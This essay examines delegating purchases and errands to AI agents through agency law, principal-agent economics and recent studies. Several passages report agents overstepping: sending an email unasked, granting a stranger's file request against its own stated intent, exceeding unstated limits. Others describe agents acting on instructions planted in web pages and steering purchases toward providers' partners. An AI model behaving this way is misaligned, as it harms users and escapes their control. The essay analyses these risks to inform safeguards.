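# Delegating to software that acts for you: authority, consent, oversight and money

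## What changes when software acts instead of the user

An AI agent is software that takes actions toward a goal someone has set. It is usually built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Companies sell agents for online errands such as comparing prices, filling in forms, booking, buying and cancelling. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025. Operator ordered groceries, reserved restaurant tables and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser much as a person would, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt recounts in *Governing AI Agents* (2026).

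The *principal* is the person or organization the software acts for. The *provider* is the company that supplies and runs the software, and the *counterparty* is the shop, website or person on the other side of the deal. The word "agent" causes confusion because it already had a legal meaning. A *legal agent* is a person or firm that the law recognizes as acting for someone else and owing them duties. A company's buyer can be a legal agent, but software does not become one just by being called an AI agent.

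### One click, four jobs

In an ordinary purchase, someone who needs a kettle opens a shop's website and finds one for $45. The page shows a photograph, the delivery charge, a link to the terms of sale and a "Place order" button, which the person presses.

Pressing the button to buy a kettle does four things: it shows that someone had the offer on screen, gives consent to buy that kettle at that price, authorizes the payment, and leaves a record of the time, account and amount that everyone can check later. People tend to read the offer carelessly, and hardly anyone follows the link to the terms. But the same person does all four things at once, so in a dispute the buyer, the shop and the bank are at least arguing about one event.

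When an AI agent runs the errand, the buyer types on Monday morning that they want a decent kettle, under $50, by Friday. The buyer gives no further consent, and the instruction does not specify a particular kettle. Permission to pay may date from the spring, when the buyer saved a card in a digital wallet. Around noon the software, running on the provider's computers, loads pages from several shops and places an order at one of them. No person sees the offer. The record of the purchase is split among three parties. The provider has the instruction, the shop has the order (which may look like any other customer's), and the bank has the merchant's name and the amount. The buyer first sees the kettle when it arrives on Thursday.

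That is usually fine, but suppose the kettle cost $49 and delivery another $15. Did the buyer agree to pay $64? The provider has the buyer's instruction, which might settle the question, but the shop has never seen it and the bank has only the total. If the buyer had clicked to pay, the question would hardly come up, because the total would have been shown above the button. Much of the difficulty of delegating to AI agents lies in reconnecting the jobs a click did all at once, now that they happen at different times and in different companies' systems.

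### What people handed over before

Software was doing some tasks on users' behalf long before language models. A standing order tells the bank to pay the landlord $900 on the first of every month. The tenant consents once, and the payments continue for years without anyone checking them, which is tolerable because they never vary. A subscription is less predictable because the seller can raise the price and the customer may forget that it renews. A rule-based bot that bids up to $60 in the last ten seconds of an auction can act while its owner sleeps, but it can only do what its rule describes. If the auction site moves a button, the bot may stop working.

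Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated how far software should act for its users at two conferences in early 1997. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at things on the screen, act in small reversible steps and see each result within about a tenth of a second. Putting a kettle in an online shopping basket descends from this way of working. Maes thought that users would have to delegate tasks to software. A magazine printed excerpts from the debates as Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

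Maes's case was mostly about overload. The Web was vast, constantly changing and had no structure that could be shown on a screen, its new users had little training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. Maes added that people do not want to do some tasks even with perfect tools. They would still take a car to the mechanic even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine. Shneiderman's case was about responsibility. He argued that users will take responsibility for the result if they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next, but not otherwise. The press notice for one of the debates, at CHI 97, a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction, put his side more bluntly: agents work autonomously, while most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

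Maes had already built agents that traded. In a system called Kasbah, as Maes described it, a student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, take up to two months and hold out on price until near the end. The agent then haggled with other people's agents. Maes's group had tested it with 200 people and was setting it up for the 15,000 people at MIT. The instructions are a small example of good delegation because they set a minimum price, an end date and a strategy. They also limited what a bad negotiator could give away to $3, the difference between the asking price and the minimum.

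By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer together than its billing suggested. Maes agreed that users must understand an agent and be able to take back control, and that people should answer for the agents they run. Shneiderman allowed that adaptive methods could work out of sight if the part the user touches stays predictable. But Maes also limited her agents to jobs where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Software that books flights has gone past that limit, and Shneiderman's worry still holds on this point.

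Shneiderman later gave an example of how blame can be shared when a device acts for its user. During one debate, Maes had called Shneiderman's autofocus camera a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was using that camera to photograph the event, and most of his pictures came out blurred. The camera had focused on the centre of the frame, where it picked up the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for pressing the button, and perhaps the manufacturer for not providing useful feedback.

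An AI agent differs from Kasbah in how much the user leaves open. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, gives the example of a parent who asks an agent to book a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and to reschedule a dentist's appointment if the two clash. The software chooses how to carry out the request. Kolt explains that a language model splits the goal into smaller tasks, stores what it needs along the way and uses outside tools such as a search engine or a payment service. The user's instruction doesn't need to mention any of these steps, and the user may not have thought of many of them.

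### The economics of relying on someone else

Economists use principal-agent theory to explain what goes wrong when one party acts for another. They identify four sources of trouble, and a homeowner who hires a roofer faces all of them. The homeowner does not know how good the roofer is (hidden information) and cannot see from the ground whether the roofer laid the second layer of felt (hidden action). Their interests conflict because the roofer earns more by finishing early. And the contract does not specify what to do if the beams turn out to be rotten, because no contract covers everything (incomplete contracts).

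The textbook principal-agent model is an optimization problem. The agent chooses an effort *a*, which the principal cannot observe. The principal sees only a result *x*, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, so the pay must depend on the result, as *w(x)*. The principal picks the pay rule that maximizes the expected value of *x* − *w(x)*, subject to two constraints. The agent must be willing to take the job, and once in it will choose whatever effort maximizes the expected value of *u(w(x))* − *c(a)*, the satisfaction from the pay minus the burden of the effort. The principal can influence effort only through the second constraint, as when a commission works on a salesperson because they want the money and would rather not make the extra call.

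Three of the four problems carry over easily to AI agents. Someone who asks a general assistant to buy a decent kettle doesn't know whether it judges kettles well, can't tell whether it compared thirty of them or two, and hasn't defined "decent". Kolt gives a larger example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The software must choose the website, the customers and the type of marketing, because the instruction leaves them open.

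The principal-agent model, with the user as principal and the software as agent, fits awkwardly when interests conflict, although Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, grant that it seems right at first. The user typically did not build the software and can adjust it only slightly, mainly by wording requests differently. The provider, an advertiser or some other company may have shaped what it favours. Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals". The textbook model also assumes that the principal starts with fixed goals, whereas someone who consults an AI agent every day may come to want what it tends to suggest. This second problem seems to me harder to repair. The essay is theoretical and ends by asking for ways to measure how often such things happen.

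### Four terms from the law

The law of agency has dealt with the same problem for centuries. Its standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A café owner who sends an assistant to buy flour illustrates the basic terms.

*Actual authority* is the power the principal gave, in words or by implication. If the owner tells the assistant to buy up to twenty sacks and bring them back today, the assistant may also hire a van.

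*Apparent authority* is the power a counterparty may reasonably infer from what the principal has said or done. If the owner introduced the assistant to the mill as the café's buyer, and the mill doesn't know about the twenty-sack limit, the mill can hold the owner to an order for thirty sacks.

*Ratification* means accepting an unauthorized act afterward. If the assistant buys sugar that the owner knows nobody asked for, the owner ratifies the purchase by keeping the sugar and baking with it.

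A *fiduciary duty* requires someone to put another person's interests ahead of their own. Under this duty, the assistant may not choose the more expensive mill in return for a secret commission.

Kolt explains that, under the Restatement, a legal agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes must go back and ask. The agent also owes a duty of loyalty, so a café owner need not list and forbid every way the agent could cheat the café. Without that duty, the owner's instructions would have to be much longer.

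### Which remedies still work

Principals have three traditional ways to control an agent: rewards and penalties, supervision, and sanctions after something goes wrong. Kolt argues that all three may work poorly on AI agents. Incentives work only on an agent that wants something, and evidence that current AI agents pursue anything like self-interest is limited, though growing. Designing them to want money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. When a customer-service agent misstates company policy, the cause is often a lack of competence, which rewards don't fix. Supervision is difficult because AI agents work quickly and at scale, and because people would have to check a system that was bought because it outperforms people. A second AI agent could do the checking, but it would share the weaknesses of the first. Sanctions are a poor fit because software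 has no savings to lose and feels no shame.

The argument is strong on motives. In the terms of the textbook model, the software has no *u* or *c*, at least none that a pay rule can affect. But the provider has both. It has revenue and a reputation, and it can be sued. Kolt's proposals also include liability for those who build, run and use the software. So incentives still apply, but to a company some distance from the act. That distance matters because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, one firm may train the model, another host it and a third build it into a product, which makes it hard to show whose choice caused the harm.

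Software's actions are easier to record than a human assistant's, as Kolt also notes, because software can log what it does in a detail that no human assistant would tolerate. But reviewing the log still takes the user's time. A complete list of several hundred page loads is of little use to someone who delegated an errand to save ten minutes. If the errand was to buy a kettle, the list may not even show whether a better one was available.

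Sanctions are easier to apply to an AI agent than Kolt suggests, at least for everyday errands. Kolt worries that stopping an agent may cause significant losses in high-stakes settings, or that a capable one might resist. On a shopping errand, the principal can stop further purchases by cancelling the card or changing the password, whether or not the software cooperates, but this won't undo an order that has already gone through.

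Desai and Riedl (2026) take this approach furthest in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Desai teaches business law and Riedl computer science, both at Georgia Tech. They propose treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then asking what engineering can do about each. They rely largely on application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which one program sends requests to another. The receiving program can refuse any request outside its rules. They call such controls arguably stronger than the law's discipline of a human agent, and for some limits that must be right. A company can forbid its buyer to spend more than $500, but the buyer can still sign for $800 and leave the company with a legal dispute. A payment service that rejects every charge above $500 prevents the overspending in the first place.

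That works for limits that can be written as a number or a list, such as "no more than $500" or "only these four shops", but not for "a decent kettle". It also works only where the software can't bypass the check. Operator used the ordinary website, so a shop that put its controls only in its API would not have stopped it.

Desai and Riedl look to training for what no gate can catch. They find that current methods for fitting a model's behaviour to human values leave out loyalty and the avoidance of conflicts of interest, and they want to add both. But a trained tendency is weaker than a gate. Cheong and colleagues cite a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues in 2026, in which an AI agent's output stated that it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request concerning files. The agent granted the request anyway, whereas a rule in the file system would have blocked it.

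### Does the word "agent" mislead?

Some researchers think the legal comparison is itself harmful. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that makes much the same case as Cheong and colleagues, warns that the comparison "invites misplaced reliance" because people who hear "agent" think of a lawyer or a broker and assume that someone owes them loyalty. Cheong and colleagues say users come to expect the agent to act in their interest, keep their secrets and report honestly on what it has done. They infer this from how much users hand over, which is plausible, though a survey would be better evidence.

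Users can even be mistaken about who the principal is. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent for a flight from San Francisco to Seattle under $300. In legal terms the traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline's representative, even though the conversation feels like instructing an assistant. Even when the assistant is the user's own, its provider can use the terms of service to narrow any duties it might owe, and can ask the user to approve actions so that a bad outcome looks like the user's decision. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), nothing currently requires developers to disclose their conflicts of interest.

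*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that companies have a motive for calling their models "agentic", because a company that persuades the public of this can shift blame from itself onto the model. In 1997, Shneiderman similarly objected to press articles that treated the computer as the responsible party.

Kolt defends his use of agency law by saying that he borrows its concepts to identify problems and does not ask courts to apply the doctrine. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Scholars disagree about whether this should change. Kolt cites Matthew Scherer, who observes that agency law has always expected agents to use discretion and sometimes to defy instructions, and Anthony Bellia, who thinks that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognizable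 as agency. A middle view is that the case for applying agency law grows stronger the more autonomously the software acts.

The strict reading, which treats software as a mere instrument, can leave users with less protection in one respect, even though it stops anyone from promising a loyalty that isn't there. When a human agent goes beyond both actual and apparent authority, the principal is generally not bound unless they ratify the act. A mere instrument has no authority to exceed, so if the kettle software orders forty kettles, the shop can argue that the customer's own tool placed the order, just as if the customer had typed 40.

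## Choosing what to delegate and setting the limits

A customer who may have to pay for an unwanted order of forty kettles does best to prevent it. That means deciding, before the software starts, which errand to hand over and what the software may do while carrying it out.

### Four properties of a task

How well a task suits an AI agent depends mostly on whether someone can undo an error, whether the user can easily check the result, how much is at stake and whether outsiders see the action.

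*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses email to explain reversibility. Sending an email calls for stricter control than drafting one because only drafting is reversible. Purchases are often reversible until a deadline. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Thursday, for example, becomes irreversible on Friday.

Checking an agent's work can take almost no effort or more effort than the errand itself. A glance at a train ticket shows whether the date is right, but finding out whether the agent picked the best home insurance could take longer than picking it. If success is a matter of taste, only the user can judge it.

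The stakes are the size of the loss if an error isn't corrected. A bad recipe spoils one dinner, while a missed visa deadline can lead to someone losing their job. Errors that affect other people add a kind of loss that a refund doesn't cover. If an agent puts a meeting on the wrong day in a private calendar, the user only has to move it. If the agent has also invited twelve colleagues, the user owes them an apology as well.

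Users can often split an errand so that the software does only the safe part. For example, an agent can search for flights all night at little risk if the user makes the purchase.

How much people want to delegate doesn't closely follow these properties. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of each of nine imagined tasks they would want it to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel scored highest, averaging 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. Plane tickets are expensive and often non-refundable, so fear of loss can't fully explain the ratings. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of the answers.

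Some respondents wanted to make the final decision. One would let the AI find a time for an appointment but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming". But only 8.8% of people's answers about how the AI should work explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override its actions. People who are imagining an agent may not think of keeping that right, although twenty students who had just watched one send an email all thought of it.

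### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026), Pochampally, An and Chen tested how far students would trust OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. They chose 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 people who answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable.

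Each student did five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task the student gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. These covered the agent's success and usefulness, the student's trust in it, how much supervision it needed and how well the student understood beforehand what it would do. The last two were how much the student wanted it to ask before acting and how much they wanted to check the result. Students also wrote down the most confusing or risky part of the task. Three of the average ratings tell most of the story:

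| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to be asked first significantly more on the email than on any other task, and their trust was significantly lower than on any other task except the schedule. All 20 wrote that OpenClaw had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases like this, where the user accepts the work but regrets that the agent took a step the user would not have authorized. The schedule produced a milder form, with eight students surprised that OpenClaw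 had saved a file on the computer, although the schedules scored well.

The schedule file is clearer evidence than the email, because it came as a surprise and did no harm. The email had the lowest success rating, so some of the unhappiness may have been about the writing. Asking about the most confusing or risky part of a task also steers people toward naming a risk. And the scenario told the students to have the email sent. One of them admitted telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought a person should have reviewed the text first. In legal terms, these students had given actual authority to send the email and then wished they had kept the last step for themselves.

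Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to outsiders affect students' willingness to delegate more than the stakes do. Their evidence is that students were happy to let the agent, OpenClaw, handle the assignment check, which was designed as the high-stakes task. But OpenClaw only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Students may simply have been more willing to let the agent advise than act, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the possible causes.

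Because every student rated all five tasks, even a small sample can show that one person wants different controls for different jobs, but not how many shoppers or office workers feel the same way. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be more cautious, which is plausible but untested. Caution might also fade with practice. All the students did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which happened to send email without a preview.

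### Putting numbers on an errand

A rough calculation shows how the properties of a task combine:

*net value = time saved − review cost − p(1 − d)L*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent makes an error, *d* is the chance that the user catches it in time, and *L* is the loss if nobody does. All figures below are illustrative.

Suppose an errand takes a user 40 minutes and they value their time at $30 an hour, so delegating it saves $20. Reviewing the result takes five minutes, or $2.50. The agent makes an error 2% of the time, the user catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $400. The expected loss from errors is 0.02 × 0.5 × $400 = $4, so delegating is worth $20 − $2.50 − $4 = $13.50.

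Now suppose the user catches only one error in ten and an uncaught error costs $2,000. The expected loss rises to 0.02 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $36, and delegating has a net value of −$18.50, even though the software is as accurate and saves as much time as before.

The user could make the second errand worth delegating by reviewing it properly. If ten more minutes of checking, worth $5, raised the share of errors caught from 10% to 90%, the expected loss would fall to $4 and the net value would be $8.50. This works only if the check happens before the act or while someone can still undo it, so finding an error after buying a non-refundable ticket would be too late.

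Nobody knows *p* for their own errands, but they can check how much it changes the result. At an error rate of 5%, the first errand would still be worth $7.50. The second, without the extra checking, would need an error rate below 1% to break even. An average also doesn't show how bad the rare case is, which matters to someone who couldn't absorb a $2,000 loss. The calculation also leaves out the students' discomfort at an adequate email, unless the user counts it as a loss.

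### From a request to a grant of authority

A human assistant who has booked the same traveller's flights for years may need only "Get me home by six on Friday", but software needs more detailed instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's briefing for payment companies and merchants, recommends specifying the type of transaction, the amount, the permitted merchants and the timing. The instructions should also make clear how much discretion the agent has over anything the user left out.

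A grant of authority for the trip home might look like this:

| Part of the grant | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Search for flights and buy one economy ticket in my name, scheduled to land by 6 p.m. on Friday. Do not change or cancel any other booking. |
| Amount | No more than $450, including taxes, bags and fees. |
| Sellers | The airlines' own websites only. |
| Expiry | Wednesday at 9 p.m., or once you have bought a ticket. |
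| Other agents | Other software may help to search. It may not buy, and it may not have my card or passport details. |
| Anything else | Choose a ticket that I can cancel free of charge. If there is none, ask me. If I don't answer, don't buy. |

The line on permitted actions separates searching from buying and protects any return flight the traveller already holds. It should identify things exactly, with a booking reference if there is one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance job, such as deleting old files, using 2,208 wordings that ranged from precise to vague. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it touched the wrong thing or did more than the job required. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main cause of wrong targets. Agents were barely less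 likely to act when the wording signalled wide or irreversible damage. Booking travel is a different job, but "my flight on Friday" is just as vague if the traveller has two flights that day.

The amount covers the whole bill, which would have settled the dispute over the kettle's delivery charge. A payment system may be able to enforce the amount as a hard cap, a limit applied before any money moves.

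If the authority has no expiry date, an agent that found nothing by Wednesday might find a bargain on Thursday, after the traveller has bought a train ticket. Goodwin also wants users to be able to narrow or withdraw the authority easily, and wants the change to take effect before the next transaction.

The grant includes the line on other agents because an agent may pass part of its work to another, which may pass it on again. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent will tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a hard rule, so a small misreading at the start can pass down the whole chain. Under this grant, a misreading by the search software can lead to a bad suggestion but not a purchase.

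### A ticket that follows every instruction

Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching everything the user specified, but the connection leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the purchase was unauthorized, because anyone who asks for a ticket means one that a traveller can use. The provider could reply that the ticket met every condition the user listed.

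Only the last line of the sample grant would have stopped this ticket. The ticket could cost $430, come from an airline's own website and be scheduled to land at 5:40, all within the other limits. The traveller could add a minimum connection of two hours, but that would also rule out good one-hour connections on domestic trips with hand luggage. A better rule would depend on the airport, whether the trip crosses a border, the bags and whether both flights are on one ticket. It would still fail to cover a change of airport or a transit visa. Twenty such features, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations, and whether one feature matters often depends on the others.

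The roofer's contract, which didn't mention rotten beams, had the same kind of gap. People can work with incomplete contracts because they interpret them using the institutions and customs around them, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes research on AI that can do the same. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract would have to define the right action and its reward for every possible input and output, and real applications have far too many for that.

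Users also leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention, and a missing limit is harder to notice than a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each omission by removing one kind of information at a time from 48 computer tasks. It tested 20 combinations of AI model and surrounding software, for 20,160 runs in all. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of the runs and stayed within the limits in 98.7%. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%, which a user would notice. When the limits were missing, agents completed 77.5% of the runs but stayed within the limits in only 4.7%.

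The 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience, because the instructions no longer contained the limits that Huang and colleagues scored the agents against. The researchers also supplied tools for forbidden actions, which made the limits easy to break. But users are in a similar position, and the finished work doesn't show them whether the agent read a private file to produce it. Huang and colleagues advise users to state which actions and data access they permit before anything else.

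### Narrower grants, default rules and questions

A narrower grant of authority limits the damage even if the software misunderstands everything else. If the payment system enforces the cap and allows only one purchase, the worst the traveller can face is a useless $450 ticket and the consequences of missing Friday evening. But a narrow grant can also rule out a purchase the traveller would want. The last seat that lands before six may cost $460, or may be available only through a travel agency. The limits also don't prevent the software from choosing a bad $430 ticket over a good one.

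Default rules cover situations nobody foresaw, and the provider sets some of them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for faithfulness to what people intend and good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, adds that agents should fill in missing details while controlling real-world side effects. These aims are sensible, but they don't let a user predict whether an agent will accept a one-hour connection.

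Judgment was also unreliable in the models of early 2026. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with requirements that users would expect but not state. For instance, a model asked to delete old documents to free up space shouldn't delete the only copy of an active project. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This score understates how well it would do on ordinary errands, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all their trial models passed. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2-pro.

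The user's own default can be much simpler, such as "Choose a ticket that I can cancel free of charge." The user can give this instruction without having to think about customs halls. The software may still book the one-hour connection, but the user has a chance to notice the problem and get a refund. However, flexible tickets usually cost more, and some errands can't be undone.

When neither a limit nor a default covers a question, the agent can ask the user. Agents are already expected to do this under agency law. Under the 1958 version of the Restatement, an agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations is ordinarily not authorized to act on it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this rule and turn the idea into a test. Each assumption behind an action must be confirmed by what the agent has seen, settled by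 the user's answer, or disclosed while someone can still undo the action. In Goodwin's example, the agent assumes that the traveller can make the connection. It could look up how long customs takes at that airport, ask the traveller, or book a refundable ticket and point out the short connection.

Whether an agent asks before acting depends heavily on what its search results show. Zhao and colleagues ran 16 tasks such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", sometimes with two matching reservations. Thirty-six older models went ahead in 80% of runs when there was only one match, and in 20% when the search listed two. When the search showed one match but gave a count of two, they went ahead in 54%. The newest Claude and GPT models tested never went ahead in either of these two-match cases. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they went ahead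 in 93% to 100% of runs.

More caution would not solve that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act without asking equally often whether there is one matching record or two, if nothing it can read distinguishes the two cases. An agent that asked every time would avoid the mistake, but it would also question users unnecessarily when they have only one reservation. A better search page, or a user who supplies the booking reference, removes the problem.

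Agents can also be bad at asking for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models not specifically trained to clarify either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They propose training models in both when and what to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which compared older models on incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average nearly halfway through the work or later.

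An agent's question helps only if someone answers it in time. The traveller may be in a meeting when the agent finds the last refundable seat, and the price may go up before the meeting ends. Under the sample grant, the agent does not buy if it gets no answer, which suits someone who could take the train instead. A parent with no other way home might prefer to let the agent buy without an answer, but with a lower cap.

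## Checking whose interests the agent serves

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from making bad choices within the limit. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the second seller. The user gets the right item within the budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai call this the *agentic loyalty problem*.

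### One agent, several masters

A human broker who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty, which also forbids serving a second principal unless everyone involved agrees. Some brokers do it anyway, such as the real estate brokers Cheong and colleagues mention, who steer clients toward homes that pay a higher commission. But the client knows whom they hired and can sue. A seller who wants to influence a broker has to persuade or bribe that person, whereas the companies behind an AI agent can shape how it chooses before the user types anything.

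Several companies can affect which kettle an AI agent buys. The model's developer does so through training. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys a record player from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller opposes animal cruelty, in line with values the developer trained into the model. The provider, which may be the same company, can add a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, those of the company building the product second and the user's third. Tool suppliers decide what a search returns, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers that deliver advertisements to agents. Sellers write the listings and may pay for a better place in the results.

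*The Quiet Bundling* shows how much the software around a model can affect its choices. The researchers gave coding agents 25 programming tasks that required a connection to some company's AI model, and let the agents choose the company. Claude Opus 4.6, running inside Anthropic's own coding tool, chose Anthropic more than 80% of the time. Without the tool, the same model chose Anthropic 22% of the time. The researchers traced the difference to text that the tool supplies to the model, including a description of when to use Anthropic's service. The text contains no instruction to favour Anthropic, and the choice may suit programmers who already have an Anthropic account. But anyone who tested the model alone would have missed the effect.

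Cheong and colleagues also describe *third-party capture*, in which an agent ends up serving someone it was supposed to deal with on the user's behalf. A lawyer knows who the client is, but an AI agent can't reliably verify who wrote what it reads, and may mistake text on a web page for an instruction from its principal. It may then act on a stranger's words, even though they give it no authority from its principal.

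A legal agent must also tell the principal any facts the principal would want to know, such as the $425 offer. In what Riedl and Desai call the *disclosure problem*, the counterparty may not know whom the agent represents. A restaurant might welcome a booking made by a regular customer's software but not one made by a reseller's. If a human agent hides who the principal is, the restaurant can hold that agent to the deal, but software has no money to pay with. Riedl and Desai expect ordinary payment checks to identify the buyer in most purchases. The problem remains for bookings and negotiations that happen before any such check.

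### Steering and over-reliance

The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an agent might not be a "faithful servant". Companies could steer people toward products that earn the company more but suit the user less, possibly at higher prices. The CMA adds that detailed personalization could make steering harder to notice. That is plausible, because users who all get different recommendations can't easily compare them.

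The CMA treats over-reliance as a separate risk from steering, but over-reliance also makes steering harder to notice. People who delegate for a long time may defer too readily to the agent and become worse at noticing when its choices don't match their preferences. For example, someone who hasn't compared broadband prices for three years may no longer know what a good price is. Switching to a rival service is also harder if users can't transfer the agent's memory of their preferences.

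The CMA's example is an agent that manages a household's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. The CMA suggests training such an agent to disclose its incentives and affiliations, and having it ask for confirmation before high-risk actions. It also says that steering that harms consumers' economic interests is likely already unlawful. According to *Free agent?*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for misleading practices, whether people or AI agents carry them out. But the CMA's paper is mostly about what might happen. It describes most consumer agents in early 2026 as limited and cautious, and doesn't measure how often they steer consumers.

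### How agents choose between products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models to choose something suitable for a typical person, in eight categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. In 500 versions of the page per category, they shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

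| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These figures come from a standard statistical model of choice. Each product *j* has a score *U<sub>j</sub>*, and the agent chooses it with probability exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. The score is the sum of the effects of position, tags, rating, number of reviews and the logarithm of the price, and a constant for each product.

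The same model can be used to express the value of a good position as a price difference. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top added 1.224 to its score, and the coefficient on log price was −1.623. A product in the top row could therefore cost about 2.1 times as much (exp(1.224/1.623)) and still sell as often as it would in the bottom row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset only a 17% higher price.

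The models also favoured different columns, with GPT-4.1 tending to choose from the first and Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain ranked list instead of a page. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect of timing. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for a proposal. Every model tested chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time. Even in the most balanced case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business could gain more by replying quickly than by offering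 a better price.

Position in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices in that market. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, although both had shown clear position effects in Allouah and colleagues' shop. A bias measured on one website may therefore not appear on another.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a seller can gain from one sentence in a listing. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six of the cues won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so they looked equally powerful. But the price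 increases needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest of these cues, the models would choose a $121.40 pair of headphones as often as an equivalent pair at $100. Responding to a cue can be rational, because a claim that many customers chose a product is useful information if it is true.

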